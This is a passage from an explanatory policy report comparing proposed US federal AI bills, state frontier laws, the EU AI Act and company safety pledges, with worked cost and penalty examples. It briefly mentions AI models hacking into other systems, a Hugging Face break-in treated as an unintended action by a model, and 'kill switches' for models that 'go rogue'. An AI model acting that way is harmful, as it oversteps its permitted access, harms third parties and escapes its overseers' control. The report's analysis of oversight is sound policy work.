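Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", or IVO, licensed by the Commerce Department. An IVO would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards were good enough, which a compliance auditor doesn't do. If a company promised to hold back only models able to guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen, as in the earlier example, an IVO could object that the promise was too weak.

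The bill doesn't expressly require IVOs to test models themselves. But an organisation applying for a licence must tell the Commerce Department which benchmarks and methods it plans to use, so most would probably do some testing or hire a specialist to do it.

The standard that IVOs would apply is unusual. A company's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose an IVO estimates that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people:

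1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 expected deaths a year

If the company shows that the model should save 150 lives a year by speeding up medical research, the model passes, assuming only lives count. It passes even if a cheap safeguard would halve the risk, because the bill compares total benefits with total risk, regardless of whether the company took every reasonable precaution. Nobody can estimate the benefits or the risk very well, and the company would have a reason to be optimistic about the benefits.

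The reporting rules are stricter. An IVO must report at least every six months and send the report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company can't withhold it. The company has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether the fixes are adequate. Federal officials can also demand the unredacted report, which SB 315 doesn't let Illinois officials do.

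Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified proved unacceptably risky, unless the IVO had recommended adequate fixes that the company ignored. But the bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that backed the bill, wanted "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes", in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Because the bill limits lawsuits so tightly, most of that accountability would have to come from the threat of losing a licence.

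### How the government could stop a model

Under the July bill, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary could skip this in an emergency.

Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March 2028, and it takes effect immediately. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the secretary must decide by 10 April. The provisional order expires on 15 April at the latest, so the secretary must issue a final order by then to keep the model suspended. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it after making a new finding.

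The developer can't ask a judge whether the facts justified the provisional order until there is a final order, though it can bring a constitutional challenge earlier. It could therefore lose about six weeks of sales to a mistaken order before any court examined the evidence. That is a serious power, but letting a dangerous model run during a six-week court case could be much worse.

The penalties are far heavier than the states'. A developer could owe up to $1 million for each violation of the audit and reporting rules, and each day counts as a separate violation, so an audit 30 days late could cost $30 million. In Illinois the maximum for a first violation is $1 million. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and individuals who wilfully defied one could go to prison for up to ten years.

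In return, the bill would protect developers by making these orders the only way for any part of the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. When the government used export controls to take Anthropic's newest models off the market in June 2026, Anthropic had no comparable timetable to rely on. If officials had used the same justification under the FRONTIER Act, they would have had to give written reasons, hold a hearing on request and meet deadlines.

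The bill would also have closed an odd gap in the state laws by treating a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. In the earlier example of weights stolen on 1 March 2027, the developer would have to tell the Commerce Department by noon on 4 March, although it would not have to report the theft to any of the three states.

It is unclear whether the bill would override those state laws, and courts would probably have to decide. The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, third-party audits and incident reports. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, describes this as taking precedence over new state laws, which suggests that existing ones might survive. But the bill gives no cut-off date, and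 it covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them. A developer could argue that "new" means any duty that the federal law doesn't already impose, which would put the existing state laws at risk.

States would keep their general laws, such as consumer protection, and their power to protect children from AI systems.

### The tougher bills of December

By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

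The table also includes a draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October.

| Proposal | Who checks the company or its models | Can the government block a model? | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Compliance auditors; licensed IVOs for the largest developers | Yes, if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Preempts some rules on disclosure, audits and incidents |
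| FRONTIER Act, revised | IVOs | Yes | Keeps stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Yes, and every advanced model needs approval before release | Keeps stronger ones |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, if the danger seems unacceptable | Keeps stronger ones |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Outside evaluators, who need no licence | Only if it shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Preempts some |

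In the United States, a company can currently release an AI model unless someone finds a reason to stop it. The MONITOR Act would require the company to wait for permission, as a drug company does. China already requires permission, although its officials mostly check content. Schiff had argued in September for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

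The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. It may also leave companies needing two audits. Illinois appears to accept a federal law in place of its own only if the federal audit also covers incident reporting. The audit in the July bill covers only the safety framework, so it might not satisfy Illinois if Trahan kept it unchanged.

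The SAFE AI Act, the most ambitious, would have government staff test models before a company used them, even internally, and would require models to meet government safety standards. Because the evaluators would work for the government, they would not need licenses or depend on developers for fees. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

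It would also treat liability differently, by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like this kind of harm. OpenAI already faces a class action over it, but the plaintiffs rely partly on a California computer-crime law that legislators didn't write with autonomous AI models in mind.

The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timetable. The government could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, they would begin in January 2029, a year after Illinois's audits begin.

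### Why none of this is law

There are many proposals, including plans from other Democrats such as Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, but getting one through Congress has been much harder. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

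Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and preempt state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Hashim and Irwin describe a bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, which may be the same one, and thought it was a long way from a deal.

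Democrats take control of Congress in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could produce a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Trump opposed federal legislation as recently as the end of September and could veto a bill. Of the three December proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and it has just one. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who hasn't formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

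States are legislating without waiting for Congress. California legislators opened their new session in December with bills on AI that improves itself and on independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

### OpenAI's blueprint

In its blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI proposed that CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release and that private assessors would carry out yearly audits. CAISI would not be able to block a release, however bad the results were.

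The Institute for Security and Technology annotated the blueprint in June 2026 and found several weaknesses. It said the evaluations would mean little until CAISI had enough staff to keep up with every frontier release. It also said the blueprint assumed that a new industry of private assessors would appear, although there are only about five frontier laboratories and the government might be able to assess them faster and more independently. The SAFE AI Act later chose government assessment.

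In the blueprint, OpenAI also says that companies should face liability for severe harms, with no "blanket safe harbor", or general protection from lawsuits. The institute thought this liability would give the other duties consequences, but that OpenAI had stated it only as a principle. The wording leaves room for narrower protections, such as the Illinois liability shield OpenAI backed in April.

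OpenAI went further on 15 September, when its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told legislators that the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits for the largest companies. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as OpenAI's first support for a federal requirement of this kind. The bill was then still the July version, which would have preempted some state rules, so OpenAI may have hoped to trade the audit for the single national standard it has consistently wanted. The revised bill offers no such trade, so OpenAI's position on it will be better evidence of how much the company values the audit itself.

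### Anthropic's two proposals

Anthropic has been less consistent. In a September essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier development and for giving evaluators "employee-like access" inside AI companies so they could check whether a company kept its safety commitments.

The draft law that Politico published a month later was milder. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported. Evaluators wouldn't need a licence, so a company might be able to choose a friendly or inexperienced one. The government would have to convince a court before it could stop a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let it act first and defend itself afterwards. Anthropic's approach protects companies better against political or careless orders, but the government would have to prove its case while the model, if the government is right,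 is most dangerous.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. That explanation might well be true, since early drafts of bills are often careless. But the company had been showing the text to Congress in confidence, and it promised the correction only after the text became public.

In November, Amodei published a tougher outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. It also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

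The outline goes beyond the October draft in at least one important way, because blocking a training run means intervening before a dangerous model exists. In 2024 Anthropic opposed state intervention before any harm occurred, though its view may have changed as its models became more dangerous. An essay also commits Anthropic to much less than a bill does, because nobody can vote an essay into law. Anthropic's revised draft will be better evidence of what it would accept.

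### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported that David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, often by making it harder for new companies to compete.

Parts of the plan could protect Anthropic's lead. Anthropic already employs safety researchers and works with outside testers, so mandatory testing would cost it less than it would cost a company starting from nothing. But the 60-to-90-day wait would fall mainly on the companies with the strongest models, and their rivals could use the time to catch up, so it would be a strange rule for a market leader to propose if it wanted to protect its lead.

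Supporters of the September call for a slowdown included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk. Their companies compete fiercely with Anthropic, so the call probably wasn't just a scheme to help it. Their agreement is less reassuring to smaller companies, which might suspect all the leaders of wanting the same protection. Schiff accepted the companies' requests as sincere and said he was "glad" that the biggest ones were "clamoring for regulation".

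The October draft raises a different worry, that a company might use its influence to get weak rules. The draft would have left evaluators unlicensed, required a court case before any model could be stopped, and overridden some state laws, all of which would have been convenient for Anthropic. It looks more like regulatory capture than the November outline does, although it would also have meant weaker requirements for Anthropic's rivals.

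### The other large companies and their investors

Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has said that governments will need to define the "safe frontier" for AI development in law in 2027, according to Newsweek. This is a call for binding rules, but it leaves open who would test models and what would happen to a company that went beyond that frontier.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have been more positive about voluntary commitments. At the signing of the White House accord in September, Zuckerberg called it "a start", and Huang said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Neither remark commits the speaker's company to supporting a law.

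Some investors, including the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, want a federal law mainly because it could override state laws. The three December bills would instead add heavier federal rules on top of the state laws these investors already dislike.

### An industry body, or rivals testing each other

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Member firms fund FINRA, which writes rules, inspects members, and can fine or expel them. A government agency oversees its work.

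*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating a body to test advanced models before deployment. Such a body could pay technical staff well and update its tests faster than Congress could change a law. Requiring every company to use the same body might also prevent developers from threatening to hire a more lenient auditor, as they can when auditors are private.

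FINRA works because American law requires almost every firm that sells shares to the public to join. Membership in a body that AI companies set up themselves would be voluntary, so members could leave after a bad result, and a company with poor safety practices might never join. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as measurement standards and a duty for companies to fix the problems evaluators find. Congress could impose that duty, so the standards body would work better as an addition to federal law than as a substitute for it.

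Musk has suggested that rivals test each other's models before release, including "three or four of the leading Chinese companies". Competitors have the expertise and computing power that other testers often lack, but they also have a reason to exaggerate a rival's faults and to learn whatever they can from its unreleased model. Anthropic and OpenAI seem very unlikely to give a Chinese competitor a version without safeguards, particularly when the US government has objected to Britain seeing some models first.

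### The White House accord

The companies' most concrete offer is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed it. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although both had signed the voluntary White House commitments of 2023.

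The signatories made four commitments:

- to set up internal controls that monitor what their models can do and how they behave,
- to give an internal team enough power to deal with risks, including models that hack into other systems,
- to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work, and
- to have an independent committee of the board review the findings and the company's response.

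Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He also said that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", even though the accord is an agreement to bring outsiders in.

The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the White House published these deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

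| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent board committee that will check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

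The dates are useful because outsiders will soon be able to ask each company whether it has hired an auditor. They also come a year before Illinois requires anything similar. The last commitment is weaker than the others, since a company only has to "aim" to hold the meeting.

### What the auditors will actually do

It isn't clear what the auditors will measure the companies against. The accord sets no common standard, and the companies have until a month after hiring their auditors to settle their own minimum standards for controls. A company could ask its new auditor to help write them, which might produce better controls, but the auditor would then be judging its own work.

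Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and independent reviews of auditors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain business if the government or the companies adopted stricter requirements. But the criticism is right, and nonprofits that don't sell accreditation have made similar points about AI auditing.

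A company also doesn't have to finish an audit by any particular date. It could sign a contract on 31 December 2026, receive the report in 2029 and still meet the deadline. The auditor might spend two weeks reading policies or a year examining the company's systems.

The published deadlines don't include one for releasing the results, so a company could share a bad report only with its board and perhaps the White House. SB 315, by contrast, requires companies to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Desai recommends that reports state their scope and limits clearly, because a customer could easily mistake a good result on a few controls for approval of the whole system.

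Finally, the accord has no penalty, and Duball reported that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. A company that missed a deadline might suffer some embarrassment and annoy an administration that has shown it can take a model off the market. The risk of annoying the administration is a real incentive, but it depends on what officials choose to care about, so a company can't know in advance what would provoke them.

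The accord would be more convincing if the companies filled these gaps voluntarily. They are free to publish the auditor's name, the scope of the work, a completion date and the main findings. Anthropic and OpenAI would only be starting early, since both have endorsed an Illinois law that requires most of this from 2028.

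## How do duties and costs differ between large and small developers?

The six companies that have agreed to hire auditors under the White House accord are all very large. Smaller developers have different duties, and how demanding these are depends a good deal on whether they sell in Europe.

### Three invented companies

Company A has revenue of $20 billion and has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Company B has also trained a model that passed 10^26 operations, but its revenue is $80 million. Company C has the same revenue as B and a smaller model, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. All three sell their models in Europe and in the three American states with frontier laws.

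B must rely on investors' money, as many AI start-ups do, because training its model would cost well over its yearly revenue. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, and spends 40% of that capacity on useful work, would need about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $140 million. C's model would cost about $42 million on the same assumptions.

The table shows each company's duties once all the state laws are fully in force.

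| Duty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| States: publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | No | No |
| States: transparency report with each new model | Yes, including risk assessments | Yes, basic facts only | No |
| States: report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| States: send officials summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | No | No |
| New York and Illinois: register and pay fees | Yes | No | No |
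| Illinois: yearly compliance audit | Yes | No | No |
| California and Illinois: protect whistleblowers | Yes, and run an anonymous channel | Yes | No |
| EU: technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU: evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Gluck writes that neither California's law nor New York's is "scoped to apply to small developers", but later in the same comparison lists duties that B would have. For example, B can't mislead the public about catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois, it must also tell its safety staff about their rights, either through a workplace notice or in writing once a year.

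The states can't fine B for breaking these rules, because the penalties apply only to large developers. But under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a safety employee who suffers retaliation can sue B, and the court can make B pay the employee's legal fees.

C has no duties under the state frontier laws, but it has the full set of duties in Europe. According to CSIS, the EU's basic duties start at about 10^23 operations and the heavier ones at 10^25. C must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the higher threshold. It can argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk, but it has to comply unless the Commission agrees. If C is based outside the EU, it also needs a representative there.

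If B sold only in the United States, it would have much lighter duties than C, even though training B's model took more than three times as much computation.

### When B passes $500 million

Suppose B's revenue passes $500 million during 2028. B becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, and all its new duties start that day except the Illinois audit duty, which starts on 1 April. B must publish a framework, give staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns, file registration statements in New York and Illinois, and start sending summaries of its internal risk assessments.

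B should see this coming, since it can track its revenue during the year. A company that waited until its 2028 accounts were final would already be late. Latham & Watkins advise companies approaching the thresholds to prepare well in advance.

The revenue test includes affiliates, so if A bought B in June 2027, B would appear to become a large developer immediately because of A's 2026 revenue. A minority investment wouldn't have the same effect, because an affiliate has to control the developer, be controlled by it, or share an owner that controls both.

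If B's revenue fell to $490 million in 2029, B would stop being a large developer on 1 January 2030, even if its models had become more dangerous.

B would also start paying towards the cost of administering the laws. Under the New York State Senate and Illinois General Assembly texts, large developers pay "pro rata" shares, but the fee provisions don't specify what the shares are proportional to. If an office cost $3 million a year and six companies split the bill equally, each would pay $500,000. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company at the threshold and 0.0025% for A. A split based on revenue would bring these percentages closer together.

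### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Most small AI companies build on someone else's frontier model instead of training their own. A company that only uses another developer's model through an API has none of the duties in the state laws. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the Illinois law as aimed at developers of advanced systems "rather than typical AI users or companies that deploy AI tools".

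The rules are less clear for fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on its own data. Suppose C gives up its own model and fine-tunes A's, adding 10^24 operations to the 3 × 10^26 that A used. C would not count as a frontier developer in California or New York, where a developer must itself have used more than 10^26 operations on the model. Illinois's definition doesn't make this explicit, so a strict reading could include C, though legislators probably didn't want to regulate every company that adjusts a large model.

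In Europe, the Commission's guidelines treat a fine-tuner as the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original:

1/3 × 3 × 10^26 = 10^26

C has used a hundredth of that. C probably doesn't know how much computation A used, because companies rarely publish the figure. In that case, C can compare its own use with a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and it is still below that threshold.

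So C could shed almost all of its European duties as a model provider by becoming A's customer. That makes sense for safety, since A has already assessed the model and C has changed it only a little, but it also gives small companies another reason to depend on large ones.

The American definitions leave a gap when two companies each do a large part of a model's training. If one company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and another trains it further with 5 × 10^25, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the 10^26 threshold. But neither company reached the threshold itself, so in California and New York the model would apparently have no frontier developer to report on it.

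### Releasing open weights

The state laws have no exemption for open-weight models. Publishing the weights lets other people use, modify and copy the model, which counts as deploying it. A small developer that published its weights would still have to publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents. A large developer would need its full framework, although the part about protecting weights from theft covers only unreleased weights.

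B's duties are less clear after a stranger downloads its model and changes it. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, three trade groups asked for a clear statement that a developer's duties end when an unaffiliated company substantially modifies its model. SB 53 doesn't contain one. It requires each developer to report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and B could reasonably argue that a heavily altered copy is no longer its model. B might also never hear of an incident involving such a copy, because it can't monitor models running on other people's computers.

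The EU exempts developers of models released under a free and open-source licence from some duties. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of training data. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption, so C's current model is excluded, though one trained with 9 × 10^24 operations would qualify.

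### Penalties against revenue

The next table compares the maximum penalties with each company's revenue, assuming that a euro is worth $1.15.

| Maximum penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, per violation | $1 million (0.005% of revenue) | None | None |
| New York or Illinois, first violation | $1 million (0.005%) | None | None |
| New York or Illinois, later violations | $3 million (0.015%) | None | None |
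| EU AI Act | $600 million (3%) | About $17 million (22%) | About $17 million (22%) |

A earns $1 million, the maximum fine per violation in California, about every 26 minutes. That fine would be 1.25% of B's revenue, but B is too small for a state to fine. Once B is large enough, $1 million will be at most 0.2% of its revenue. A company that broke several rules could owe more, but even ten maximum fines in California would cost A 0.05% of its revenue, so A would probably worry more about bad publicity and angry customers.

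The trade groups still objected that California could fine a company $1 million for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty. Their concern about honest errors is reasonable, but the law already ties the size of the fine to the severity of the violation.

New York's RAISE Act originally set higher maximum fines, of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For A, those fines would have been 0.05% and 0.15% of revenue, which is still not much of a threat. California's vetoed SB 1047 instead based some penalties on the cost of the computing used to train the model, with a limit of 10% of that cost for a first offence and 30% for later ones. On the estimate above, a first offence involving a model just over the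 threshold could have cost a company $14 million, which is 0.07% of A's revenue and more than 17% of B's.

The EU's maximum fine is high enough to matter to A, but as a share of turnover it is about seven times higher for B and C. The Act sets the maximum at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which is more than 3% of its turnover.

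Under Article 99, which covers most other violations of the Act, small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two limits on fines. Article 101, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose models, has no such rule. If it did, and C qualified, C's maximum fine would be $2.4 million instead of about $17 million. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and would be unlikely to take a fifth of a start-up's revenue over a late document, but C can't rely on that when it decides whether to sell in Europe.

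### What compliance costs

Reliable cost figures are scarce. The September 2025 committee analysis of SB 53 does not estimate what a developer would spend on a framework, an evaluation or a report. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis counts costs to the state, such as an "unknown but potentially significant" amount for enforcing the whistleblower rules. Latham & Watkins expects that companies already complying in California and New York will need "only modest adjustments" for Illinois, apart from the audit, but it does not estimate the cost of the adjustments or the audit.

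*How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls estimates of what AI laws cost companies "notoriously unreliable". Its author asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours compliance would take. The exercise covered California privacy rules and a federal reporting rule, so it doesn't estimate the cost of the frontier laws. It's also hard to know how much to trust the chatbots' answers, since they may be no more reliable than the estimates they were meant to improve on.

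Chinese agencies charge about $2,000 to $11,000 to handle a filing. These are actual prices rather than estimates, but the agencies mostly prepare paperwork, and a compliance audit of a frontier developer would take much more work.

A rough calculation can still show whether the Illinois audit is likely to be a heavy burden. Suppose it takes four people ten weeks, at 40 hours a week and $400 an hour:

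4 × 10 × 40 × $400 = $640,000

| Price of the audit | Share of A's revenue | Share of revenue at the $500 million threshold | Share of B's revenue, if B needed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $640,000 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 0.8% |
| $6.4 million | 0.03% | 1.3% | 8% |

The first price is a guess, so the second row shows the cost if the actual price is ten times higher. Either amount would be negligible for A. A company just over the threshold would find $6.4 million a noticeable expense but could probably afford it. The higher price would be a serious problem for B, which is a good argument for exempting it.

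This leaves out the developer's own staff time. A large company probably has a safety team that already writes most of these documents. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic told California's legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. B would have to hire people before it could start writing the documents.

The EU doesn't exempt small companies from these fixed costs. If C needed five specialists to evaluate its model and manage its risks, at $400,000 each, it would spend $2 million a year, or 2.5% of its revenue. A could hire fifty and spend 0.1% of its revenue. The EU's Code of Practice lets a company skip the outside evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator, which might save C some money, but C would still have to test the model itself.

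### Do the rules entrench the largest companies?

Critics of these laws often argue that they protect the biggest developers from competition. The state laws are weak evidence for this, because they require very little of B. A start-up that can raise $140 million for a training run can afford to publish a page of facts about the model. The changes legislators made to the bills also mostly helped companies like B. New York's first version defined large developers by computing rather than revenue. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, so B might well have had the full set of duties. The final version exempts B from most of them until its revenue reaches $500 million.

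The critics have a stronger case in the EU, because C has nearly the same duties there as A and a proportionally higher maximum fine. Even there, C spends about 20 times as much on the training run as on the five specialists. Compliance could still keep C out of Europe, especially if most of its customers are elsewhere.

Customers may influence small developers' decisions about audits more than the law does. Suppose a bank is choosing between a large developer's model, which comes with a published audit report, and an exempt small developer's model, which has no such report. The bank's risk managers will find the audited model easier to approve. The small developer could buy an audit voluntarily, but it would then be paying the cost that legislators tried to spare it. It is unclear how often this happens, and buyers may care more about price and quality.

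The US government's unpublished testing framework probably gives critics their best argument. It is voluntary, but only a handful of companies were present when officials explained it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Smaller and open-source laboratories worry that the framework could entrench closed models that customers see as "government-approved".

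According to reports that Nolan cites, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials hadn't clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. Some people thought this would help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. Others thought it would hurt them, because customers who wanted a reviewed model would have to buy a closed one. Companies that work with open weights weren't sure whether they could submit a model.

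Nolan doesn't name any of the laboratories, so it's hard to tell how many share these worries or how much business they expect to lose. The open-weight developers that have taken public positions on the EU's rules disagree with each other. For example, Mistral signed the Code of Practice and Meta refused.

The review would also be harder on a small company. Reports suggest that a developer's own employees would have limited access to a model during the review, which can last up to 30 days. A has other models to work with, but B may have only one, and a month of limited access could stop most of its work.

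Large companies also have better access to officials. When export controls took Anthropic's newest models off the market in June, Anthropic could work with the government to bring them back and sell its older models in the meantime. The same order might have bankrupted B before officials responded to it.

Publishing the framework without its classified test questions would remove some of this advantage with very little downside. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". That overstates the legal restriction, since companies can still release a model without taking part. The phrase better describes how the arrangement might feel to a company that can't find out the rules.

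### What the thresholds miss

Exempting small companies creates the opposite danger, that one of them could build a model as dangerous as A's and almost nobody would check it. Governor Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, warning that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". The law he signed a year later kept the computing threshold and added a revenue threshold for most duties.

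DeepSeek is the usual example. Its V3 model, on which it built the reasoning model R1, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the rule of thumb for training computation:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

R1's training used about a thirtieth of the computation set as the American threshold and a third of the European one, yet the model came close enough to the leading American models in early 2025 to alarm legislators. The comparison is imperfect, because a model that was impressive in 2025 may not be dangerous by the standards of 2026. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable every year.

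The thresholds also count only the computation used to train a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, points out that a system's abilities depend too on the software around the model and on how much computation the system uses when it runs. A company could therefore make a system more capable without getting any closer to 10^26 operations.

Nobody knows exactly how many models the thresholds cover. CSIS used data from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 operations, from xAI and OpenAI, and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, since developers rarely publish how much computation they use for training. For example, Epoch AI listed no Anthropic model above 10^26, but Anthropic has published a framework to comply with California's law.

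Revenue has a different weakness in that it doesn't measure what a company can build. In August, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three other senior researchers left to start Discovery Loop. Nolan reported that Alphabet, Google's parent, was investing in the company and would supply computing for at least its first year. If Discovery Loop trained a frontier model before it had much revenue, it would have only B's light duties, unless Alphabet controlled it.

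California's expert group had warned against thresholds based on company size. In a passage quoted by trade groups that wanted changes to SB 53, it argued that small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential and risky models, and that these thresholds may also cover large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The first problem is real, but the second is small in practice, because a supermarket chain, for example, would have to train a model with more than 10^26 operations before its revenue mattered. The trade groups represent many of the largest technology companies, which would like their smaller rivals to be regulated too.

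Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) suggested a different test in a May letter to President Trump about pre-release reviews. The test would cover any developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past 12 months, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. B would qualify because of its $140 million training run, as would a start-up that had no sales but spent enough on training. C would not qualify unless it did several of its smaller runs in a year. This test seems better than a revenue threshold alone, because a company that can spend $100 million on training can afford to assess the result. But it would still miss a cheap model from a company that spends little, and free computing from an investor might not count as spending.

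Michigan's House Bill 4668 would set a lower threshold. According to CSIS, it would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million across all their models in the previous 12 months. It could therefore cover a large developer's cheaper models without covering student projects.

The European Commission's more flexible power to designate smaller models lets it respond to a surprising new model, but a small company can't be sure in advance whether it will have the heavier duties.

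An early version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, which the legislature would have to pass another bill to adopt. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. A threshold based on computing power works well for developers, who can plan their training runs in detail, but badly for outsiders, who can't easily measure how much computing power was used. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

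## How well have developers kept to what they promised or were required to do?

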